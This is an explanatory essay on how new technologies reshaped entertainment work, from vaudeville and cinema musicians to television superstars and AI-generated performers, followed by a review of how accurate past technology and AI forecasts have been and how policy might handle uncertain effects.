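The best vaudeville theatres, called the big time, gave two shows a day and charged high prices. Small-time theatres gave more shows for less money, often with a film between the acts. Green and Laurie (1951), in *Show Biz from Variety to Video*, trace vaudeville's decline to the end of 1920, when ticket sales began to sag at theatres that showed no films. By 1927 a big-time ticket cost $1.25 to $3.30, while the new picture palaces charged 50 to 99 cents for a film and a lavish stage show. The palaces also paid stars more, so they attracted performers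 as well as audiences.

The table combines Green and Laurie's figures with theatre counts for 1925 and 1930 from Talkin' Broadway's *What's New on the Rialto* and a report from the trade paper Variety (1932). The rows count different things, but they all show the same trend.

| Date | What remained of vaudeville |
|---|---|
| 1925 | About 1,500 theatres on the vaudeville circuits |
| December 1926 | 12 big-time theatres in the whole country |
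| 1928 | 4 theatres offering vaudeville without films |
| 1929 | Fewer than 1,500 of 6,000 acts in work |
| 1930 | About 300 theatres on the vaudeville circuits |
| May 1932 | 5 New York theatres with vaudeville on the main circuit, RKO |

Sound films can't explain the first part of this decline. In 1928 only about 1,000 of the country's 18,000 cinemas could play sound, and by then competition from silent films and cheaper tickets had almost ended big-time vaudeville.

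Sound did more harm to the acts that performed between films. Studios filmed vaudeville performers in short subjects, which a cinema could show instead of hiring live performers. Audiences felt cheated at first when a theatre dropped its live acts, according to Green and Laurie, and in 1928 programmes that combined films and live acts did the best business. The Depression then gave theatre owners a strong reason to cut costs.

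People at the time disagreed about whether audiences or owners were responsible for vaudeville's decline. Sterling (1936), in *Vaudeville Fights the Death Sentence*, an article in a left-wing theatre magazine, blamed the banks that controlled the big cinema chains. Sterling wrote that the chains dismissed their vaudeville acts almost all at once and replaced them with a second, cheaply made film. The Film Daily (1932), a film trade paper, had already argued that the public wanted stars, and that Greta Garbo on a screen would outsell "a whole boatload of nobodies in the flesh". Both sources were partisan. The owners' decisions probably affected how quickly the acts disappeared, but big-time vaudeville had been losing customers for years before the banks took over.

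The Palace in New York, the most prestigious vaudeville theatre in America, gave up its two-a-day shows in 1932. It switched to continuous performances, then added films, and by November it was a full-time cinema. Its first feature was *The Kid from Spain*, starring Eddie Cantor, who had been a vaudeville star. Musicals101's *A History of The Musical* adds that some live acts still appeared between screenings until 1935.

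### Who moved to the new media

Comedians and singers had the best chance of moving to radio and film. Jack Benny was master of ceremonies at the Palace in 1927 and had his own radio programme five years later. Fred Allen started in vaudeville as a juggler. Juggling would have been useless on radio, but he could also tell jokes. Will Rogers and the Marx Brothers went into sound films. A page of Variety from April 1932 advertises a touring act called Howard, Fine and Howard, who later became famous in film shorts as the Three Stooges.

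E. F. Albee, who ran the largest vaudeville circuit, tried to keep his performers from leaving by banning them in 1922 from appearing in cinemas or on the radio. He later had to lift the radio ban because almost every star wanted to broadcast. Performers who filmed their regular acts for Warner Brothers' early sound shorts realised that they were competing with themselves, and refused to make any more unless they could use different material.

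By 1932 the old route to fame had reversed. The Film Daily observed that new performers became famous on screen or radio first, and that theatres then hired them to draw a crowd. A young comedian could no longer spend ten years improving an act in small towns. Many less famous performers looked for work in nightclubs or at summer resorts, which in the 1920s paid $200 to $500 a season plus meals and a bed. Nobody tracked what became of the thousands of ordinary acts.

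### Theatre musicians and the robot

The musicians who accompanied silent films lost their work faster than vaudeville performers did. Kelley (2010), in *Music History*, on the website of the New York musicians' union, puts their number at about 22,000 in 1926, a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians' members. A sound system cost a theatre $9,000 to $15,000, while a fifteen-piece orchestra cost nearly $50,000 a year. An owner who dismissed such an orchestra could recover even the higher price in less than four months.

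Rising demand for films did not protect cinema musicians' jobs. Weekly cinema attendance in the United States rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, but the extra showings needed no extra musicians because sound films came with recorded music. Railways, by contrast, had created work for horses because passengers still had to reach the station.

Strikes briefly delayed job losses for some musicians. In 1927 the St Louis branch of the union won seven weeks of full pay for cinema musicians without requiring them to play. Some theatres elsewhere paid orchestras to play for 90 seconds between shows. But within two years most of the country's cinema musicians were out of work.

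Joseph Weber, the union's president, estimated in 1929 that 10,000 jobs had been lost, while Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) gives 5,000. Weber's figure fits Kelley's account better, though both come from the union's side. Later counts are harder to interpret because of the Depression. In Britain, 4,478 musicians had registered as unemployed by June 1931, but the minister of labour told Parliament that she had no information on how many had lost their jobs because of sound films (Hansard, 1931).

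The union put most of its effort into persuading the public. It charged members a 2% levy, and in 1929 it planned to spend as much as $500,000 on advertisements like the one with the harp-plucking robot. Weber insisted to Time that the union was "not trying to hinder the development of any industry". In 1930 the advertisements began including a coupon for joining a new Music Defense League, and the union announced that 1,785,229 people had signed up within sixty days. Joining required almost nothing of them, and weekly cinema attendance reached 90 million that year.

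The New York branch wanted stronger measures. In 1929 its members proposed royalties on sound films, with the money going to unemployed musicians. In 1936 it called for a boycott of cinemas without live music and sent pickets all over the city, but the national union refused to support direct action against the studios or a ban on recording. The branch gave up in July 1937. In 1942 the national union changed its mind and stopped its members from making records. The ban lasted until the record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each disc, which funded free concerts by live musicians. Musicians now got a share of the money from the technology that had replaced them, although the cinema orchestras did not come back.

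### Rosen's explanation of superstar pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) how one technology can make a few performers rich while others lose work. His explanation requires that customers prefer one very good performer to several mediocre ones, and that the technology let that performer serve a much larger audience at little extra cost.

In a hypothetical town, audiences value the best comedian 10% more than an ordinary one. Theatres sell tickets, while television stations earn less per household from advertisers.

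| | Theatre | Television station |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 1,000 people | 50,000 households |
| Income per person or household, ordinary comedian | $1.00 | 10 cents |
| Income per person or household, best comedian | $1.10 | 11 cents |
| Income per night, ordinary comedian | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Income per night, best comedian | $1,100 | $5,500 |
| Extra value of the best comedian | $100 | $500 |

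Two theatres competing for the best comedian will pay up to $100 a night more than they would for an ordinary one. Two television stations will pay up to $500 more, although the comedian is no funnier. If 3,000 of the town's theatregoers stay at home to watch, three other comedians lose their audiences.

A more general version of the model shows why the gains should be greatest at the very top. If the lowest pay in the profession is m, the share of performers who earn more than some amount w is

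(m / w)^k,

where k becomes smaller as large audiences become cheaper to serve. Suppose k falls from 3 to 2. The share of performers who earn more than ten times the minimum rises tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The share who earn more than a hundred times the minimum rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. The minimum itself also falls, because customers have moved to the stars, and some performers leave for other work.

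### Koenig's test with television stations

Economists used Rosen's theory for decades without much direct evidence that technology caused the pattern. Koenig (2023) tested the theory on American entertainers in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, using the same uneven spread of television that Gentzkow had used to study voters.

Early television stations had to make most of their own programmes because recordings looked poor, few cables could carry a live programme between cities, and federal rules required a station's main studio to be in the community it served. When a station opened, local performers could therefore reach a much larger audience. The 1950 census is a good source on this period because it recorded people's pay in 1949, when 62 stations were on the air.

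Koenig's comparison group was cities that had been next in line for a station when regulators froze new licences from 1948 to 1952. Regulators imposed the freeze because an error in their model of how far signals travelled had caused neighbouring stations to interfere with each other. These cities missed out on a station only because of that error.

Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets, each a city or town and the area from which people commute to it. The study covers actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers in the censuses from 1940 to 1970. Koenig's model, like Gentzkow's model of turnout, allows for lasting differences between places. It also allows for national changes in each profession, and estimates how much top pay changed with each additional local station.

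Each station raised the share of local entertainers among the best-paid 1% of all Americans by 4.14 percentage points, which Koenig calculates as a 92% increase. Pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 20%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. The gains were larger the closer a performer was to the top, as Rosen's theory predicts:

| Group of local entertainers | Increase in its share of their total income, per station |
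|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 97% |
| Top 1% | 57% |
| Top 10% | 26% |

These income shares are less certain than the first result. The census did not record exact incomes above a certain limit, so Koenig had to estimate them from an assumed curve.

Performers below the top earners lost out. Fewer entertainers earned middling pay, between the 25th and 90th percentiles of all American workers, and more were in the lowest quarter. Koenig estimates that the number of jobs for entertainers fell by about 13% wherever people could receive a television signal, though the data are consistent with a loss of anything from 1% to more than 20%. Signals reached well beyond the cities that had studios, so a small town could lose work for its own performers without gaining any stars.

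Several checks suggest that television was the cause. Top pay did not rise for entertainers in cities where the freeze had blocked a station, or for doctors, engineers or managers in cities that had one, so a general boom among high earners is an unlikely explanation. The most convincing check came after 1956, when the videotape recorder let stations broadcast good recordings from elsewhere. Stations ordered more than 70 recorders almost immediately, and production moved to Los Angeles and New York. By the 1970 census, places with early stations had lost their advantage, though national stars went on earning more than local ones ever had.

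The organist Korla Pandit shows what this meant for a local star. He pretended to be Indian, wore a jewelled turban and played exotic music several days a week on a Los Angeles station. Viewers voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition, but he never achieved it. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

Most of the new stars had already been successful before television. Koenig located 59 leading television performers of 1949 in the 1940 census, and about 60% of them had been in the top tenth of earners. Top pay also depended on competition between employers. It hardly rose in cities with only one station, because the station had no rival that might hire its stars away.

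Some of the figures changed between drafts. In a February 2021 working paper, Koenig put the increase in the top 1%'s share of income at 50%, compared with 57% in the published study. The estimates of audience growth varied more. In the February draft, Koenig compared an average live audience of 1,165 people with the about 75,000 households a typical station could reach, but also estimated that a new station nearly tripled the audience of top entertainers. In a December 2021 draft, Koenig described the growth as roughly tenfold. Far fewer households watched any one programme than were within range, so the 75,000 figure exaggerates the change.

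### When AI gives the performance

Television made one person's performance available to many more people, and generative AI can do the same. In November 2025 the actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey announced deals with ElevenLabs, a company that makes artificial voices, to license artificial copies of their voices. A performer with such a copy can work in several places at once and in languages they don't speak. Rosen's theory would predict even larger rewards for performers with the most famous voices and less work for everyone else who records narration.

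AI can also produce a performance that no person gave. In September 2025 Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actor and producer, told a film industry meeting in Zurich that talent agencies were interested in representing Tilly Norwood, a young actress her company had generated with AI. Rick On Theater's *Tilly Norwood, AI Actress* (2025) collects press reports of the dispute that followed. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, said Norwood was a character generated by a computer program trained on the work of countless actors "without permission or compensation". Van der Velden replied that Norwood was a work of art and "not a replacement for a human being", but she had earlier hoped Norwood would become the next Scarlett Johansson.

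Suppose the stations in the hypothetical town can use AI to generate a comedian at almost no cost who brings in 10.5 cents per household, between the ordinary comedian's 10 cents and the best comedian's 11. No station will pay the ordinary comedian anything. The best comedian brings in only half a cent more per household than the AI comedian, so a station will pay at most $250 a night. Television raised the best comedian's pay, but the AI comedian reduces it, and a small further improvement in the AI would eliminate it. The money the comedians lose would go to the owners of the AI system or, if several companies sold similar ones, to the stations and their viewers.

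Early evidence from freelance work looks more like this than like Koenig's results. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that, on a large online marketplace, freelancers in occupations such as writing and editing got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less after ChatGPT was released. Illustrators and designers had similar losses after image generators were released in 2022. Freelancers with the best records did no better than the rest and may have done worse, whereas the best-paid performers in Koenig's study gained the most. Their study covers one marketplace and only the first months of AI systems much weaker than today's, so it is better evidence of who loses than of how much they will lose.

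Musicians face many AI-generated songs, but few people have chosen to hear them so far. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said that it was receiving about 50,000 entirely AI-generated tracks a day, a third of its new music. They made up only about 0.5% of listening, and much of that came from fraud by people using automated players to collect royalties. But a few had found real audiences, and Forbes reported that autumn that three AI-generated musicians had appeared in the Billboard charts.

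SAG-AFTRA also said that audiences "aren't interested" in computer-generated performers. The musicians' union said much the same about recorded music in 1929 and was wrong. Norwood's first film, a two-minute comedy sketch, is weak evidence either way. Critics hated it, but it got hundreds of thousands of views, largely because of the controversy.

The history of vaudeville partly supports the actors' view. Audiences gave up seeing performers in person but stayed loyal to particular people, such as Garbo and Benny. If audiences today still want to follow a real person's life and career, famous actors will keep an advantage that better technology can't remove. The cinema musicians lacked this advantage because few customers knew their names. Their closest equivalents today are extras in crowd scenes, voice actors in advertisements and composers of background music.

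SAG-AFTRA's contracts require producers to notify the union and bargain with it before they use a synthetic performer, a protection that the musicians of 1929 mostly lacked. This requirement gives the union some control over the studios that sign its contracts, but none over a company that makes films without human actors. It also does little about performances that AI developers have already copied. Vaudevillians who saw that their films were competing with them could keep their best material off the screen, but actors can't withdraw old films that have already helped to train an AI system.

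## How good technology forecasts have been

To find out how well people usually predict technology, researchers have to score whole sets of forecasts, including the dull ones, not just the old forecasts about electric light, cars and television that people still quote.

### Why lists of bad predictions prove little

Lists of famous bad predictions include only forecasts that failed, so readers can't tell from them how often forecasts come true. A list of twenty failures could come from a thousand forecasts of which 900 came true, or from a thousand of which 100 did.

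Many of the entries are also doubtful. Nobody has produced a contemporary source for the prediction of nine feet of manure, the parliamentary committee's dismissal of Edison or Darryl Zanuck's remark about the plywood box.

Correct forecasts seldom appear on these lists, partly because they now sound obvious. *Things To Come* (1999), in Invention & Technology, reviews a magazine article that the inventor Hudson Maxim wrote around 1899 about inventions the world still needed. Maxim expected people to telephone Peking from New York as easily as Brooklyn, send portraits by telegraph and see inside the living body. He also dismissed the car and the aeroplane, and a list of blunders would include only those two forecasts. He may have doubted them because he had struggled to build a car himself and his brother had had little success with flying machines.

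However, the lists of foolish quotations can include only what somebody said, so they leave out the failure to foresee a technology at all.

Luke Muehlhauser studied the record of forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he observes that people who think long-range forecasting is possible hand-pick predictions that look prescient, and people who think it is impossible hand-pick failures.

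### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright scored the whole list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and found about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Eight experts independently graded each forecast "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?", and Albright counted it as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

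The best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst went to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright's explanation was that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. The economist John Kay noticed the same contrast in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone extrapolating from 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and too little change only in electronics.

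Anyone who had dismissed all 100 innovations would have been right slightly more often than Kahn and Wiener, but would have missed the computer, which mattered more than most of the failures combined. Sceptics look worse than they were because people rarely collect doubts that proved correct, such as those about human hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, though they may not have meant this as a probability. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, uses a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as evidence of their confidence. They would have bet on these at odds between one to five and five to one, which correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought each innovation on the main list was more than 83% likely, they expected at least 83 of the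 100 to come true and were badly overconfident.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, draws a milder conclusion in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He argues that a forecaster can be overconfident and still useful. A set of bold predictions is informative if nearly half of them come true and the reader treats each one as roughly an even bet.

### What counts as a hit

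Hit rates in later studies range from 14% to 76%, largely because the studies define success differently. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead, including many about population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) tested only whether the technology would exist by 2020.

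| Study | Forecasts scored | Test of success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Average expert grade of "Okay" or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 long-range forecasts, 128 of them on technology | Happened near the predicted date | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
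| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | Exists, with partial credit | 76% |

The 76% comes from a lenient test. A weapon counted if any developed country had successfully tested a complete system, even if no army used it. Edison's electric light would have passed such a test in 1882, about four decades before half of American homes had electricity. All ten judges worked for the US Army, and the forecasts came from only five sources, one of them a novel. Even so, the pattern resembles Albright's, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects.

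Predicting when something will happen is much harder than predicting whether it will. Fye and colleagues found that experts were the most accurate about whether an event would occur, while statistical methods were the most accurate about when. The predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, despite forecasters' optimism about new technology.

The studies disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. In Fye's sample the hit rate fell sharply beyond ten years. Mullins found almost no difference, with 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. Part of the reason may be that Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents for their rigour. The allowed margin of error also grows with the length of the forecast, so long-range forecasts can match the hit rate of short-range ones while being less precise. A thirty-year forecast can be nine years out and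 still count as a success.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Mullins's team judged 761 forecasts specific enough to try checking, but could check only 435 of them. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually have nothing to compare the forecasts with, such as a poll of ordinary people taken at the time. Muehlhauser concludes that we can learn little from these old exercises about how feasible long-range forecasting is.

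### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions, which reduces selection bias. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

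It also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting one set from the other gives a rough comparison between them, leaving out the ambiguous cases:

| Writer | What technology could do | Technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 correct (73%) | 12 of 37 correct (32%) |
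| Clarke | 85 of 167 correct (51%) | 44 of 110 correct (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 correct (41%) | 5 of 26 correct (19%) |

All three did worse when their predictions depended on how people would behave. Similarly, forecasters who correctly expected cars to replace horses also predicted quiet, uncongested streets. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* cites a 1950 magazine that imagined waterproof furniture for the year 2000 but assumed that a housewife would still be hosing it down. However, the samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and Arb had to guess the dates of most predictions.

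The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged them much more harshly. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. The three whom Luu could score got between 3% and 10% right. Luu blames their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. People with deep knowledge of a field did better, but Luu picked those examples from memory, so the comparison is weak. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, so a high hit rate may just mean the forecasts were easy.

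Measured accuracy also depends on who does the scoring. Admirers credit the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but Luu graded the list behind one such claim and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two assessments of a different set of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. In those assessments, about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 almost three times as many were false as true.

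### Three arguments for limits to foresight

Some thinkers have argued that parts of the future are unpredictable in principle, however skilled the forecaster. The philosopher Karl Popper did so in the preface to "The Poverty of Historicism" (1957), which attacked the idea that history follows laws that scholars can discover. In short, the argument is:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
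2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover in future.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The claim about discoveries follows from logic, because anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a person in the Stone Age who predicts the wheel. When listeners ask what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe one, and in doing so invents it.

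Popper's argument allows many kinds of forecast. A forecaster can predict that batteries will improve without knowing how engineers will do it, just as computer companies predicted for decades that chips would improve. A forecaster can also work out the consequences of existing knowledge, as Arrhenius did in 1896 when he calculated how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature. Popper was arguing against prophecies of history as a whole, and he accepted predictions of what would happen under stated conditions, such as those economists make.

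In "Uncertainty and Technological Change" (1996), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained why even inventors misjudge how an existing invention will be used. New technologies start out crude, which makes their later uses hard to see. People also look for ways to improve the system they already have, so they saw the first railways as feeders for canals. And an invention made for one problem often turns out to suit another. The steam engine, for example, pumped water out of mines before it was put to other uses.

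A technology's uses also depend on other inventions. Rosenberg writes that lawyers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first saw no reason to patent the laser because light had no role in telephone service. The laser became essential to telephone networks only after other researchers developed glass fibres clear enough to carry light over long distances. A forecaster in 1960 would have had to foresee both inventions and their combination.

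Rosenberg's examples are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often inventors are wrong. Edison correctly predicted several uses of electricity before he had a working lamp. Rosenberg's reasons explain why forecasts of a technology's uses tend to be incomplete, and why the uses they miss may be the most valuable. Those reasons apply less to forecasts of how well a technology will do a task people already want done.

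In "The Social Control of Technology" (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem for governments that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

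Neither half is true of every technology. Yandell Henderson warned about leaded petrol soon after it went on sale, but companies kept selling it, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Late change is also sometimes possible. Refrigerators and spray cans worldwide relied on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but governments agreed to restrict the chemicals in 1987, and industry replaced most of them within about a decade. This was easier than replacing the car would have been, because only a few manufacturers made the chemicals and they could sell substitutes.

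### The record of forecasts about AI

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Famous failures like these are weak evidence on their own, but a broader sample points the same way. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a large survey of experts whose forecasts included "high-IQ machines" by 2000. Mullins checked 61 of the survey's forecasts on many subjects, and only 16% succeeded.

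Recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute scored the first 38 questions in September 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the results. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

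| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise would prove little. Faster general progress in AI made all four of these results more likely, so they were not independent, and multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities, which gives about one in 32,000, understates the chance that all four would occur. But that chance can't be higher than 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely result. The superforecasters therefore badly misjudged the pace of AI, even if a single error explains all four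 misses.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed only 10,000. Their low estimates for AI therefore did not come from general doubt about new technology.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The second rule is extrapolation, which the manure story is supposed to discredit. The rules were hard to beat partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare disasters that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat extrapolation.

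The institute had hoped that forecasters' short-term accuracy would show whose views on human extinction deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between their accuracy and those views. Short-term results may be more useful for judging which subjects can be forecast further ahead than for judging which forecasters to trust. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that accuracy fell faster over longer ranges on topics where experts had no advantage at shorter range.

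The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. At the end of that year it released a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than its previous model had. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 moved the forecasts sharply earlier. All the group's forecasters on the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

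Forecasters should change their dates when new evidence arrives, so such revisions don't prove that the forecasts are worthless, as critics sometimes claim. A series of revisions in the same direction is a warning sign, because someone who expects to push the date back next year should push it back now. Luu finds this pattern in Kurzweil's forecasts of unlimited life expectancy, where the predicted date has moved later by more than a year per year. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved later and then earlier. This doesn't make them right, but it does suggest wide uncertainty, and anyone planning around a single year should allow for another large change. The forecast for 2027 will be easier to check than most, though a deliberate slowdown would leave it untested.

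### Predictions of doom and the lack of a common standard

The political scientist John Mueller thinks warnings about AI belong to a long series of failed prophecies. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) begins with a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. The Cold War then ended with almost no direct fighting between the great powers.

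This is another list of predictions chosen because they failed. It is also biased because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction. Mueller's examples are still good evidence that eminent people can be far too certain of disaster, but weaker evidence that the dangers were imaginary. Mueller agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, and fear of nuclear war was one reason governments negotiated limits on weapons.

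Mueller also objects that people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can hardly be proved wrong, because if everyone is still alive in ten years, they can say they were "90 percent right". The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose an observer considers two people equally credible, one who puts the risk at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1%. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so after ten safe years the observer should consider the second only slightly more credible, at about 53 to 47. A safe decade would therefore give almost no support to the 0.1% estimate either. Both sides would be easier to judge if they also predicted earlier developments, such as particular AI abilities or accidents.

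In *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, the historian Nils Gilman (2026) thinks the trouble lies in how society now judges claims about the future. He points out that prominent people predict both economic growth of 100% a year and human extinction, and that neither claim disqualifies the person who makes it. In 2016, by contrast, many people considered Donald Trump's promise of 4% growth wildly ambitious. For decades, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, gave people a common basis for arguing about computers. Gilman says people have no such basis for AI and cannot plan sensibly without one.

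Gilman is right that the range of respectable opinion is extraordinarily wide, but a consensus can also be wrong. In 2022, the superforecasters largely agreed that AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal level in mathematics by 2025, and anyone who relied on that forecast would have been unprepared. Gilman also says flatly that neither 100% nor 20% annual growth will happen, without explaining what justifies that confidence. Publishing probabilities and scoring them regularly could provide part of the missing standard for judging forecasts, though this would work slowly for events that are decades away or can happen only once.

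### What to do when nobody can foresee the effects

People derive three policies from the claim that a technology's effects are unforeseeable. Some want governments to leave the technology alone because regulators would guess wrong, an argument that was part of Davies's case against precaution. Others want to hold the technology back because the unknown harm could be severe. Collingridge wanted society to prefer technologies that it could monitor, correct and abandon cheaply, so that it would still be able to adapt.

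The economist Tyler Cowen stresses "radical uncertainty" about AI and asks what kind of civilisation would turn away from more intelligence. The philosophy site Daily Nous, which quotes him, replies that uncertainty doesn't make speculation pointless, and that saying AI's effects will be as unpredictable as those of fire or printing is itself a bold prediction.

A hypothetical example shows why uncertainty alone cannot settle the choice. A new technology has a 90% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 10% chance of bringing only harm. Banning it gives a result of 0. Staying adaptable, for example by monitoring the technology and keeping an alternative in use, lowers the result by 15 but prevents 90% of any reversible harm. The table gives the average result of each policy.

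| Size of the possible harm | Leave it alone | Stay adaptable | Ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, reversible | **80** | 74 | 0 |
| 500, reversible | 40 | **70** | 0 |
| 2,000, irreversible | −110 | −125 | **0** |

The chance of harm is the same in every row, but the best policy depends on how large the harm is and whether people can undo it. In practice a ban also has drawbacks, as Davies argued, and these may be just as hard to foresee.

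If nobody can estimate even the chance of harm, this calculation is impossible, and the choice of policy depends on attitude to risk. With equally little knowledge, someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome would ban the technology in all three rows, while someone who cares only about the best possible outcome would leave it alone in all three.

The case for each policy therefore also depends on what the technology is like. Leaving it alone makes sense if mistakes are likely to be small or easy to correct. Precaution makes sense if the harm could be permanent and relatively little is lost by waiting. Staying adaptable depends on people noticing the harm while they can still change course. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to prepare for that before the technology spreads.

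## Where the comparisons break down for advanced AI

Which of these policies suits AI depends partly on how closely AI resembles technologies that societies have already absorbed. People who doubt the resemblance point out that AI agents pursue goals, that advanced AI might do most kinds of work, and that AI already helps to improve AI. They also argue that AI is advancing unusually fast, that some of its accidents could be irreversible, and that surviving earlier changes is weak evidence that humanity will survive this one.

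### AI as normal technology

The best-known defence of the historical comparison is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use the title to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like "a separate species" that will either save or destroy humanity.

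Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages: developers improve the underlying methods, companies turn these into products, early users try the products, and organisations change how they work. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the last stage had not really begun even in software, where coding agents spread early. He expects it to take decades, as the rebuilding of factories around electric motors did.

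In mid-2025 fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, used its more capable reasoning models on a given day, according to figures Narayanan cited in an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly. That suggests slow adoption, but in August 2025 OpenAI released a version in which reasoning turned on automatically, and Altman reported within days that the shares had risen to 7% and 24%. People were slow to change their habits, but OpenAI could change the product for everyone at once. No electricity company could do that with the machines in its customers' factories.

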